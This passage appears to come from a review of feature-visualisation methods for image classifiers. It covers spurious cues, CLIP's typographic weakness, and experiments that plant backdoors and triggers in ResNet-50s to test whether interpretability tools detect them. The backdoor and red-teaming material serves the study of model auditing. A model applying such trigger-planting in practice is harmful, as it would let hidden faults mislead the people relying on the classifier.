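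This assumption is weaker than a generator's, since average magnitudes contain no information about arms or grass, but it can still distort a check. Regular fine stripes across a whole image concentrate most of its energy in a few waves, which the constraint forbids. If a network relies on such a texture, the visualisation may therefore not show it at full strength. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a spurious feature may require an image that departs from the natural spectrum.

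MACO also produces a transparency mask. It averages the gradients from all the steps and fades out the areas where they were small. This removes clutter, but it could also hide a weak cue.

### Matching the activations of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real photographs instead of maximising an activation. To visualise a class, it records the activations that 50 training photographs produce in several layers, then alters an image until each channel's activations have the same distribution as in the photographs.

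The program compares distributions by sorting their values. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the new image, and 2, 8 and 4 in a reference photograph. The largest value in the new image should match the largest in the photograph, and so on, so the targets are 8, 2 and 4. The mean squared difference is (9 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 3.7, and the program lowers it by gradient descent. With several photographs, it averages their sorted values first. Positions don't matter, so a wheel may appear anywhere, but an image with twenty wheels would match poorly if the photographs contain four. This discourages the repeated patterns that fill other methods' pictures.

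This is a serious drawback when the picture is used to check what a network has learned. If the 50 photographs of dumbbells contain arms, channels that respond to arms will be active in them, and the program will adjust the picture to bring it closer to that activity, even if those channels have no effect on the "dumbbell" logit. The picture then partly shows what the photographs contain rather than what the classifier learned from them.

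Görgün and colleagues deal with this for units inside the network by multiplying each activation by a relevance score before comparing distributions. The score estimates how much the activation contributes to the target unit. If grass is common in photographs of birds but contributes nothing to a beak detector, its score is near zero, so it has little effect on the comparison. An attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation calculates the scores by passing the target unit's activation backwards through the layers and dividing it among the inputs, so the picture is only as reliable as that division.

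For whole classes, they normally leave relevance out because the resulting pictures are easier for people to understand, although less faithful to the network. Their standard picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, shows a whole mushroom. With relevance included, it shows little more than the cap and the colour of its spores, which they take to be what the network uses. Someone checking for spurious cues needs the more faithful version, but comparing the two could also be informative. For example, an arm that disappears once relevance is included probably came from the photographs.

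### Steering a diffusion model with words

A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and gradually removing it, often guided by a text prompt. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) keeps both the diffusion model and the classifier fixed and optimises the prompt. Inside the model, each word of a prompt is a vector of numbers. The program adjusts one or more vectors by gradient descent until the resulting images make the classifier give the chosen answer. It uses fresh noise at every step, so the finished prompt produces many different pictures.

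For CaffeNet, the pictures for "bee" show flowers but no bee, those for "dog sled" show dogs, snow and trees but no sled, and those for "flagpole" show the US flag. The 2016 generator produces bees for "bee". Pennisi and colleagues argue that it conceals the network's bias because it can only produce images like those it was trained on. Alternatively, the unit may respond strongly to either bees or flowers, and each method found one of these peaks. Testing the unit on photographs of flowers without bees could show whether flowers alone are enough to activate it.

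The missing bee is more informative than an extra arm would be. If a picture of a dumbbell includes an arm, the prior may have added it. But if the classifier labels a picture "bee" when it contains no bee, something else in the picture was enough for that label, even if the prior added the flowers. A strong prior is therefore more useful for showing that a cue is sufficient than for showing which parts of a complete scene the network uses.

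Pennisi and colleagues also automated the check. For each class, they took the five most important units in the layer before the logits, made ten pictures for each unit, and used a segmentation program to measure how much of each picture the class's object filled. If the average was below a threshold, they called the unit spurious. They compared the results for 90 classes with Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people had judged the same units using heatmaps. For animals and other living things, agreement was above 80% for classes where people had found all five units spurious or none of them, but about 50% for classes with a mixture. The researchers attribute the drop to the human labels. They may be right, but the mixed classes are also the hardest for an automatic method to judge. They also report that some random starts get stuck and produce unclear images.

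Optimised vectors may not correspond to real words, so *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to actual words. The language model BERT fills the gaps in a sentence such as "a picture of …", and the program optimises only a set of vectors placed before the sentence, which influence BERT's choice. The gradient reaching these vectors was too weak at first, so the researchers had the program record the words that had activated the target best on average and train BERT's choices towards them. A vision-language model then describes the successful pictures and writes a report on the classifier's likely biases.

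A report in plain English is easy to read, but several large models help produce it, and any of them could add its own associations. For example, a diffusion model prompted only with "dumbbell" might add an arm, and the report would then mention arms. Words also miss some visual details. When 100 people compared the pictures with heatmaps of real photographs, they favoured DEXTER for similarity of meaning and DiffExplainer, which uses vectors instead of words, for shape, texture and colour. This fits the argument in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that prompts may suit class outputs but not internal features that are hard to put into words.

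### What the automatic scores measure

Fel and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues both ran experiments with people and also scored their pictures automatically. The first set of scores measures whether other classifiers recognise the pictures. Fel and colleagues made 500 class pictures from each of three networks and showed them to six other classifiers. For pictures made from a version of ResNet, each of the six recognised between 82% and 97% of MACO's and between 20% and 64% of those from the 2017 recipe. For a vision transformer, the ranges were 48% to 84% for MACO and 25% to 62% for the 2017 recipe.

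Two scores measure realism, and lower is better on both. The first is the distance, in a network's activations, between a picture and real photographs of its class. For the vision transformer, it was 1,097 with MACO and 1,817 with the 2017 recipe. The second, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares a set of pictures with a set of photographs. MACO's lead on FID was small, at 242 against 258.

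Görgün and colleagues tested whether the network used to generate a picture assigns it to the right class, and whether CLIP does. CLIP is a separate model trained to match images with captions, so it provides a more independent check. They included DeepInversion, an older method that raises the class's logit while matching some statistics of real activations. The numbers are the percentages of pictures that each model labelled correctly.

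| Pictures | From ResNet50, judged by ResNet50 | From ResNet50, judged by CLIP | From ViT-L-16 (a vision transformer), judged by ViT-L-16 | From ViT-L-16, judged by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 recipe | 21.3 | 6.7 | 25.3 | 1.7 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 44.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 99.8 | 68.2 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 64.8 |

CLIP recognises VITAL's pictures nearly as easily as real photographs, and slightly more easily for the transformer. MACO does much worse here than in its own paper, where other classifiers recognised most of its pictures. The two results don't contradict each other, because the networks, image sizes and judges differ, but they show how much a score depends on the set-up. A network can misclassify a picture made for one of its own classes if another class's logit rises more. Görgün and colleagues found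 that irrelevant features in the pictures often caused the network to misclassify them.

Pictures can score well and still be unreadable, as DeepInversion's results on ResNet50 show. It has the best FID, 36 against 59 for VITAL and 361 for MACO, and ResNet50 classifies every picture correctly, but CLIP classifies fewer than a third correctly. The FID here uses ResNet50's own activations, so it measures how closely the pictures resemble real images in that network's features.

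None of these scores measures whether a picture is faithful. An ordinary photograph of a man lifting a dumbbell would score well on all of them without showing whether the classifier relies on his arm. If a classifier had learned to label any bare forearm a dumbbell, a faithful picture might show only a forearm. CLIP would probably not label that a dumbbell, so the picture would get a low CLIP-based score even though it exposed the fault. Other ImageNet classifiers might label it a dumbbell, but perhaps only because they had learned the same spurious cue.

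Activation is a more relevant measure for checking what a network has learned. For 90 units inside ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared each unit's response to the generated pictures with its response to the 50 photographs that excite it most. VITAL pictures produced a stronger response than these photographs in about 56% of comparisons, and MACO pictures did in about 26%. Although MACO is designed to produce high activation, its pictures usually activated the units less than the photographs did.

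The constraints partly explain why the pictures look natural, but they also lower the activation. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's mask, crops and added noise, the average logit on one transformer rose from 5.1 to 11.7, while the pictures' distance score from real photographs rose from 572 to 707. Removing the random changes from the 2017 recipe raised the logit from 3.2 to 12.4. The readable pictures are therefore far from the network's maximum. Some of the lost activation was surely meaningless noise, but the logit doesn't measure how much came from features the network relies on in photographs. Fel and colleagues warn that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well.

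### Networks that give clear pictures without much help

Changing the network can also make the pictures readable. In adversarial training, a program slightly alters each training photograph in whatever way most increases the network's error, and the network learns to give the right label anyway. Fel and colleagues note that noisy, high-frequency patterns appear less often in pictures from networks that resist such alterations.

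If adversarial training made the slopes in the earlier pixel example ten times smaller, the same invisible change would raise the activation by 1.5 instead of 15. Because tiny changes would no longer raise the activation much, the optimisation would have to make large, coherent ones, which people can see.

But the clear picture shows only what the network with this training has learned. An ordinary network trained on the same photographs has different weights and may rely on fine patterns that the robust network does not use. The noise in the ordinary network's pictures partly reflects its sensitivity to those patterns. If the robust network's picture shows a dumbbell without an arm, the ordinary network may still use the arm to recognise dumbbells.

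This limits some of the findings above. Pennisi and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 both for their comparison with Salient ImageNet and for the example in which visualising "padlock" produces a pattern of wood with no padlock. Those results apply to that network, and an ordinary ResNet-50 would need to be checked separately.

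## What inspections of real networks have found

We can learn little about a network from a suspicious visualisation until someone tests the suspicion on other images. Some researchers have done this much more thoroughly than others. The most thorough tests were on a group of units that have nothing wrong with them.

### Curve detectors

An early layer of InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a convolutional network from 2014, has ten units whose pictures show curves, each at its own angle. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) investigated whether these units really detect curves. The pictures still showed curves when a diversity term pushed them to differ from one another, which is good evidence that the units don't respond equally strongly to something else. But the pictures show only what activates a unit most, so the units could still respond weakly to quite different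 things.

The researchers therefore studied one of the ten, unit 379, on ImageNet photographs. It is active in about 11% of cases, seldom strongly. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, so someone who looked only at those photographs might have called it a clock detector. To see which part of each photograph mattered, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to unit 379 and made a picture of the result. These pictures highlighted the curves in the photographs.

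Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred angle. The groups separated cleanly by activation. Some images he had not counted as curves still activated the unit, and the attribution pictures showed faint curves in many of them. He may well have missed those curves, since by then he was seeing afterimages, but that explanation relies on one kind of feature visualisation to defend another.

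A harder problem is that when unit 379 activates, it usually does so weakly, often on images without an obvious curve. The researchers suggest weighting each image by the strength of the activation. If a unit outputs 1 on 90 images and 30 on ten others, the ten contribute 300 of the total 390. With this weighting, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of unit 379's output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, which is plausible but does not rule out a second function.

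The researchers got more direct evidence by drawing curves of known radius and angle and feeding them to the network. Some of these drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and those that raised it most matched the curve in the unit's picture. Two straight lines meeting at a corner activated the unit less, and rounding the corner raised the activation. But barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations.

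If a person has understood a unit correctly, they should be able to build a copy of it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, had argued that the connections between units contain algorithms that people can find and understand. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and others worked out from the weights how the network builds curve detectors, then wrote new weights by hand using the same ideas. The hand-written units responded much as the originals did to drawn curves with a range of radii and angles. This match would be hard to achieve with a badly mistaken account of the units, but it is weaker evidence about how the originals respond to the many photographs that activate them only slightly.

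The pictures also show short, unexplained lines that stick out from the curves at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues considered wheel spokes, clock markings, fur, and a side effect of how the network builds the units, but did not clearly favour any of these explanations. The lines also appear in networks trained on a different collection of photographs. Someone checking a classifier would have to decide whether such a detail was a fault, and months of work on ten units did not settle it. The researchers say they understood the basics at first glance, but the whole study took much longer than the week they had expected.

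Another unit, in the next layer, seemed to detect upward curves but also responded at two other angles. Dataset examples showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, which explained the extra responses. Inspection can also find features that nobody would have thought to look for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen units in InceptionV1 that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other.

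### Errors that the pictures predicted

In March 2019, researchers at Google and OpenAI published *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, which maps what a whole layer of InceptionV1 responds to. They fed a million ImageNet training photographs through the network and recorded the layer's activations at one random position in each. A program placed similar sets of activations near each other on a flat map and divided the map into a grid. It then averaged the activations in each cell and made a picture of the average.

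The program also labels each cell with the class that the cell most supports. To estimate a cell's support for a class, it multiplies each activation by the rate at which the class's logit rises with that activation, then adds the products. If a cell has activations of 2 and 5, and the "fireboat" logit rises by 3 per unit of the first and 0.1 per unit of the second, the cell contributes about 6.5 to that logit.

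Many of these contributions come from an object's surroundings. Cells that show only water support "starfish" and "sea lion", and cells that show people support "hammer" and "flute". Associations like the arm in the dumbbell picture are therefore common, at least in this network. They don't necessarily cause errors. For instance, cells with windows support "fireboat" but support "streetcar" even more, and water and buildings help the network tell the two apart.

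*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that adding a picture of a baseball to a photograph can change the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark", a surprising result predicted from one comparison. The atlas shows why this happens. The ball's red stitching on white leather presumably resembles a shark's gums and teeth. Few people would think to try a baseball without the atlas. A plain white ball of the same size would make a good control, since any pasted object also covers part of the photograph.

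An atlas can miss a spurious cue in two ways. It contains only what the sampled photographs activate, so a cue absent from the sample won't appear. In an atlas for a single class, filtering the activations can also remove a cue. For example, fish often appear with snorkellers, but a filter that keeps only activations that support "snorkel" more than any other class may drop the fish because they support a fish class more.

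In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) found units in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to pictures of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". If such units affect CLIP's answers, a written word should be able to override the object in a photograph. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that CLIP identified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it as an iPod. Several dollar signs on a picture of a poodle activated a unit for finance, and CLIP labelled the dog a piggy bank. OpenAI, which built CLIP, said this degree of abstraction creates a new way to attack the model.

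The apple example shows that the weakness affects photographs, not only optimised images. Similar units exist in a language model trained only on text and then given images. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that altering these units can remove concepts from the model's image captions, which is direct evidence that they affect the output.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, found other errors in a version of CLIP by comparing it with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. CLIP can classify a photograph without training on the classes, by choosing the class name whose numerical representation is most similar to the photograph's. The researchers used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to draw images that maximise

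p_CLIP(class) − p_ConvNeXt(class)

where each p is the probability that a model gives the class. An ordinary photograph of a waffle iron, which both models recognise, scores about 0. An image to which CLIP gives 0.95 and ConvNeXt 0.05 scores 0.9, so the search moves towards images that only CLIP would call a waffle iron.

The search produced plain waffles for "waffle iron", stone bridges for "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table for "wooden spoon". For "space bar", it produced the words "space bar" in front of a starry background. CLIP seems to combine the parts of a name without regard to what the whole name means. The researchers then searched a large collection of captioned web images for real examples of all four, and CLIP made the same mistakes. It also labelled seven of ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of viaducts (14%) "steel arch bridge". These errors are unusually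 good support for a finding from generated images, because anyone can count them and nobody chose the photographs for the purpose.

Augustin and colleagues used the same method to compare a standard vision transformer with an adversarially trained one of the same design. They found images with smooth, cartoon-like surfaces that the adversarially trained network classified confidently, while the standard one gave the correct class a probability of zero.

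### Units that respond to backgrounds

Augustin and colleagues also examined units in a ResNet50 that people had labelled spurious for Salient ImageNet. For "fiddler crab", they reproduced a real photograph of a crab with Stable Diffusion, then altered the image to raise or lower the unit's activation while penalising changes to the crab. Raising the activation added sand, and lowering it removed sand. For "prairie chicken", the same procedure added and removed dry grass. In both cases the network's confidence in the class changed greatly, although the animal stayed almost the same.

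A visualisation that keeps the animal fixed is more informative than one drawn from noise, which mixes object and background. An earlier method altered the pixels directly to amplify the same units. It reached higher activations but mostly produced artificial patterns and tended to lower the network's confidence in the class.

Another experiment tested whether a cue alone can lead a network to identify an object that is absent. The researchers altered images of a fireboat and an alligator to strengthen a combination of units associated with "great white shark". This changed the surface of the water, and the network classified the images as "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared. The changed water was evidently enough, but the images were generated by optimisation, which may have added details too faint for people to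 see. Photographs of similar water without sharks would be a useful further test.

To quantify the difference between spurious units and units for the object itself, the researchers measured the share of each heatmap that fell outside the object. It was between 0.77 and 0.86 for four spurious units and between 0.31 and 0.50 for four object units. The gap is in the expected direction, but eight units are very few. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty pushes the optimisation to change the background, which raises the share for every unit. People had also originally labelled the units with the help of heatmaps, so the labels and the measurement are not fully independent.

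*UNBOX* needs no access to units or gradients. A language model writes a description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier returns a probability for the chosen class. The program compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones, then tells the language model whether the last change helped and how large the next should be. It also tests words from the best descriptions one by one and keeps the five that work best.

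For "snorkel", a ResNet50 often responded to water, waves or sea animals rather than the snorkel. The atlas of InceptionV1 also linked ocean scenes to "snorkel", so two methods point to the same cue in two networks trained on ImageNet. For "space bar", a vision transformer responded to typing scenes whether or not the key was visible, and for "library" it responded to classrooms and notice boards. The follow-up for these examples was heatmaps on the generated images, which are weaker evidence than error counts on photographs.

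In two other experiments, the researchers used the program's words to improve classifiers. The first used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The program found "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. The researchers used such words to pick out training images in which the background probably didn't match the bird, and retrained the classifier to do better on them. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the correct groups were known. On a dataset of celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy was about 90%, compared with 47.7% after ordinary training. The words were therefore good enough to guide retraining, but the method also needed the training images.

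The method can find only what words can describe. It failed on "howler monkey", whose photographs often have dense foliage with subtle textures, because changing the words hardly affected the probability. The researchers measured success partly by how closely the words matched the class name, but they note that a poor match may mean that the classifier relies on something else. A further test is needed to distinguish this from a failed search. Each step takes about 15 seconds, so a search of up to 1,000 steps can take more than four hours per class on two high-end graphics processors.

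### A game-playing agent with unreadable pictures

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to play CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent's network took in the game screen, so the researchers tried to make pictures of its units in the usual way. The pictures were hard to read, and random transformations, penalties on extreme colours and a learned image generator made no noticeable difference.

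The researchers could identify features such as coins, enemies and obstacles by looking at real game screens that excited the network's units. They also changed the network's weights to make the agent blind to particular hazards, and those hazards then defeated it more often. A network can therefore have learned features a person would recognise even when the visualisations are unreadable.

The researchers' explanation is that the game requires little visual ability. The agent can rely on shortcuts, such as a small arrangement of pixels that always marks an obstacle. Features that detect these shortcuts work on game screens, which look much alike, but can respond unpredictably to other images. Activation maximisation searches among all possible images, so it produces patterns that the agent would never see in the game. Agents trained on more levels had more features that the researchers could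 interpret, which fits their suggestion that interpretable features need varied training data.

A narrow set of training images makes a network more likely to learn shortcuts and, if Hilton and colleagues are right, also makes the pictures harder to read. This would make it harder to use the pictures to find shortcuts in the networks more likely to have them. Some medical and industrial image collections may be narrow enough to cause this problem.

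### Looking during training

The best early example of inspection leading to an improvement is in Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 paper *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Instead of optimising new images, they traced the network's strong responses to photographs back to the pixels that caused them.

They repeated this after different numbers of epochs, or passes through the training photographs. Features in the lower layers settled within a few epochs, while those in the upper layers took 40 to 50. An upper unit inspected after ten epochs would probably still have been developing. Some features also appeared to change suddenly because a different photograph had begun to produce the strongest activation.

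The first layer's filters are easier to inspect because their weights apply directly to pixels and can be displayed as small images. During training, Zeiler and Fergus saw that a few of these filters were dominating the others, so they limited the size of the filters' weights. In an earlier network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, they saw first-layer filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few for patterns in between. The second layer showed artefacts, which they traced to the first-layer filters moving four pixels at a time. They reduced the filters' width from 11 pixels to 7 and the step from four to two, and the error rate of a single network fell by 1.7 percentage points.

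This is close to the hope expressed in the 2015 Google post, since someone inspected a network, changed it and got a better result. But the fault was in the network's design, and they measured the improvement with an ordinary test score, which a spurious cue may leave almost unchanged.

The 2026 study of vision transformers mentioned earlier found that features can also move between layers. A feature that disappears from one unit may therefore still be present elsewhere in the network.

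Two saved copies can also give different pictures by chance. The unit max(4d, 3a), which responds to either a dumbbell or an arm, produces an arm from three random starts in eight and a dumbbell from the other five. If the unit doesn't change between two copies and someone makes one picture from each, the chance that one shows an arm and the other a dumbbell is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. A person could easily mistake this difference for an effect of training.

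Using the same starting image for both copies removes this source of chance, but a tiny change in the weights can still change which object the picture shows. From a start with d = 0.1 and a = 0.13, the dumbbell term is 0.4 and the arm term is 0.39, so the picture becomes a dumbbell. If training then changes the unit from max(4d, 3a) to max(4d, 3.2a), the arm term is 0.416 and the picture becomes an arm, even though the unit already responded to arms before the change.

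Two simple precautions are to make several pictures from each copy, to see how much they vary when the network hasn't changed, and to feed each copy the other's pictures. In the example, the arm picture activates the new copy at 10.24 and the old one at 9.6, so the response to arms has hardly changed. Methods that search with words also vary between runs. Three runs of *UNBOX* on an unchanged ResNet50 gave an average similarity to the class names of 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so a difference of 0.09 between two copies would mean very little.

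### Testing the dumbbell classifier

Four sets of photographs can show whether the network recognises a dumbbell without an arm and whether it labels an arm alone as a dumbbell. The numbers here are invented, and each set has 200 photographs.

| What the photographs show | Answer is "dumbbell" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell and arm | 190 | 95% |
| Dumbbell alone | 120 | 60% |
| Arm alone | 40 | 20% |
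| Neither | 0 | 0% |

The network has learned something about dumbbells, since it recognises 60% of them without an arm and never answers "dumbbell" when both are missing. But it also relies on the arm. Removing the arm lowers recognition by 35 percentage points, and with samples of this size the true drop is probably between about 28 and 42. The network also answers "dumbbell" for one in five photographs that show an arm but no dumbbell, so in those photographs the arm is a harmful feature as Neuhaus and colleagues define it.

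The arm makes a difference of 35 points when a dumbbell is present and 20 when it isn't. Simple addition can produce the same counts, so this doesn't show that the network has learned the combination as something special. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a dumbbell adds 6 to the logit and an arm adds 3. The four sets then score 9, 6, 3 and 0. If the strongest rival class scores below 9 on 190 photographs in each set, below 6 on 120, below 3 on 40 and never below 0, the results match the table exactly.

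A normal test could easily miss the problem. If 90% of the dumbbell photographs in the test set include an arm, the network gets 91.5% of them right (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%), but it would get only 60% right in a shop's catalogue with no arms. If it had recognised 188 of the dumbbells without arms and mistaken only two arms for dumbbells, the arm in the picture would have reflected a harmless use of context.

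The photographs with and without arms need to match in other ways. If the dumbbells without arms are smaller, or lie in dark racks, the drop to 60% may have nothing to do with arms. Editing the arms out of photographs gives closer matches, but the editing may leave traces that affect the network. After adding armless dumbbells to the training data and retraining, the tester should repeat the counts on new photographs. A new visualisation without an arm wouldn't be enough, because the optimisation might have reached a different peak.

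### How often inspection works

Published cases can show that inspection sometimes finds a real weakness, but not how often, because researchers choose examples that make their point and few would write a paper about an inspection that found nothing. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, for example, says that its detailed comparison of "fireboat" and "streetcar" uses cherry-picked examples.

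Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network has 50 classes and relies on a harmful cue for ten of them. Someone inspects a picture for every class and finds 20 suspicious. Eight of these are real faults and 12 are false alarms, while the pictures for the other two faulty classes look normal. A paper that described only the eight successes would be accurate, but its readers would not learn that most of the suspicious pictures were misleading or that two faults had gone unnoticed. Counting the false alarms and misses requires knowing beforehand which classes are faulty.

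## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

To measure how often a method misses faults, researchers can plant some. They train a network on data they have tampered with, confirm that the network has learned the fault, and see whether the method exposes it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, includes an exercise of this kind. Every training photograph of a car has a white 5-by-5-pixel square in its top left corner, and no photograph of a cat does. Because the square's position is fixed, it is easy to count how often a heatmap's strongest point falls on it.

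The exercise also needs a network that never saw the square in training. In the textbook, adding the square to test photographs lowers such a network's accuracy only from 86.5% to 83.5%, so the network hardly reacts to it. If a heatmap for this network also marked the square, it would show only that the square is conspicuous. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes from experiments with watermarks and image lightness that explanations do depend on how much a feature stands out rather than how much it helps with the task.

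### Faulty networks among normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt used 12 normal networks for comparison. All were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with the same settings, and they differed only in their random seeds. The researchers compared them with 24 abnormal ResNet-50s. Ten of these had stark faults, such as training on very noisy photographs, which usually lowered test accuracy as well. The other 14 had subtler ones:

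- Six had a backdoor, which means they behaved normally until a particular pattern of pixels appeared in the image.
- Four had learned from photographs with the number of the class printed in the bottom right corner. The share of photographs with a number ranged from 10% to 100%.
- Three had never seen one of the classes, such as backpacks.
- One had learned from photographs with blurred faces.

The visualisations were caricatures, which exaggerate what a layer responds to in a given photograph. For each photograph, Denain and Steinhardt calculated an anomaly score:

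A = (mean of d(z, zᵢ) over the normal networks) / (mean of d(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs of normal networks)

Here z is the picture from the network under test, zᵢ is the picture from normal network i, and d is a distance designed to match how different two pictures look to people. If the normal networks' pictures are 0.4 apart on average and the tested network's picture is on average 0.6 away from them, the score is 1.5. A score near 1 means the picture is no more unusual than one from another normal network. The researchers averaged the scores over 50 ordinary test photographs and, for caricatures, also over seven layers. They counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of every normal network.

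Caricatures detected all ten stark faults. The table shows how many subtle faults they detected and gives the results for four attribution methods, which mark the parts of a photograph that influenced the network's answer.

| Method | Backdoor (of 6) | Printed number (of 4) | Missing class (of 3) | Blurred faces (of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
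| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A thirteenth normal network would score higher than the other 12 about one time in 13 by luck. With four networks, the chance of this happening at least once is about 27%, so one detection out of four is weak evidence that caricatures can reveal a printed number. Detecting six backdoors out of six can't plausibly be luck, but that result depended on averaging over layers. When each of the seven layers was used alone, two detected none of the backdoored networks and the best detected five, so someone who made caricatures for only one layer could easily have missed every backdoor.

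The caricatures may have failed because the 50 photographs had no numbers printed on them, which left no number to exaggerate. A second experiment makes this explanation less convincing. Denain and Steinhardt tested whether the anomaly score is higher for images that trigger the fault, using 40 ordinary and 40 affected images for each network. They report the probability that a random affected image scores higher than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance, and values between 0.4 and 0.6 are indistinguishable from chance.

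For the printed number, 27 of the 28 caricature results (seven layers in each of four networks) were between 0.39 and 0.64, so caricatures of images with a number were hardly more abnormal than those of images without one. Integrated gradients scored 0.77 to 0.85 for three of the networks but only 0.42 for the one trained with a number on every photograph, which surprised the researchers. For backdoors, all the attribution methods scored at least 0.94. Caricatures from the deepest layer scored between 0.69 and 0.93, and those from most other layers scored much lower.

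A network trained without any images of backpacks misclassifies every backpack, but none of the five methods detected this fault. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that removing a class from the training data hardly changes the features a network learns, because classes share most of them. Simply listing accuracy by class would have revealed the fault, provided the test set included backpacks.

The tests were easy by design, so we learn more from a failure than from a success. In practice, networks differ in architecture and training settings as well as random seed, and few developers have 12 sound copies for comparison. Half of the backdoors also involved tampering with 30% to 50% of the training data. In the detection test, a program measured whether the pictures differed, so people didn't have to interpret them. The test didn't include pictures of a class made from noise, like the dumbbell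 picture, so it is only indirect evidence about those.

### Asking people to name the trigger

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested class pictures directly, using human judges. They planted 12 faults in a ResNet50 by training it for two more epochs on ImageNet photographs, a few of which they had altered or relabelled. Each fault made the network assign the label of an unrelated class to images containing a particular trigger.

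Four triggers were small pasted images, such as a smiley face that makes the network output "bullfrog". Another four were styles, such as elephant skin, which makes the network label a photograph redrawn in that style "ice cream". The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that makes the network output "cicada". To plant these, the researchers changed only the labels, on about one photograph in 1,500, which makes the objects the most similar to a spurious cue in real data. They were also the weakest triggers, producing the planted label in 31% to 43% of validation images, compared with at least 92% for the pasted images and 82% for the styles.

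The researchers compared nine ways of making pictures. Four were versions of feature visualisation. Two of these targeted the class's logit, and two targeted units in the layer before it. In each pair, one version used the Fourier parameterisation from the 2017 recipe, and the other used a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The program changes the picture by adjusting the CPPN's weights. For each fault and method, the researchers made 100 pictures and kept the ten with the best scores.

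A separate group of 100 people judged each method, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine, making 1,000 participants. They chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time on average. If everyone who recognised nothing guessed at random, about 42% recognised the trigger (42% plus an eighth of the remaining 58% is about 49%). People who saw the pictures from all nine methods did better still, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

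CPPN pictures of the target class were among the best, while both Fourier versions were among the worst. All of these pictures targeted the same logit in the same network, so the difference must come from how each method represents and searches for an image. Someone who checked this network with Fourier pictures alone would probably have missed most of the planted faults.

The other successful methods came from research on fooling networks. They look for a small patch that makes the network give the target label when pasted into photographs of other things. Two draw the patch with an image generator. A third, SNAFUE, then looks for real image patches that produce similar activations, and discards any that the network already classifies as likely examples of the target class. If forks trigger the label "cicada", for example, the filter removes pictures of cicadas, which wouldn't reveal the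 trigger.

Ordinary class pictures have no such filter, and keeping only the ten best-scoring ones may make this worse. If a fork raises the "cicada" logit less than a cicada does, this selection could remove the fork pictures, just as keeping only the strongest image removed the arm in the earlier example.

Pictures of units inside the network helped people less than pictures of the class. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network spreads its recognition of a trigger over several units, and that pictures of many units bring in irrelevant features. Their method of choosing units may also have contributed. They doubled each unit's activation on validation photographs and kept the ten units that raised the target logit most on average. In the last layer before the logits, that average rise is the unit's weight multiplied by its average activation. In an invented example, a unit for insect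 wings with a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.5 scores 1. A unit for forks with a weight of 5 scores only 0.1 if its average activation is 0.02, because few photographs contain forks. The method therefore favours the usual features of a class over a rare trigger. The standard code also sometimes failed and produced plain grey images for the inner units.

No method reliably helped people identify the style triggers. Some apparent successes may be due to chance and the multiple-choice format. One method, TABOR, produced pictures that looked essentially like noise, but the researchers suspect that for some styles the noise happened to resemble the right answer more than the alternatives.

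They add that 12 faults are few and that planted faults tend to be unusually strong, so real ones may be harder to find. They also don't regard failure on their test as clear proof that a method is useless. They asked only about classes with a planted fault, so the results show how often people missed a trigger, but not how often people would have suspected a class without one. Participants were also told which class to look at and given eight options that included the answer, which wouldn't happen outside an experiment.

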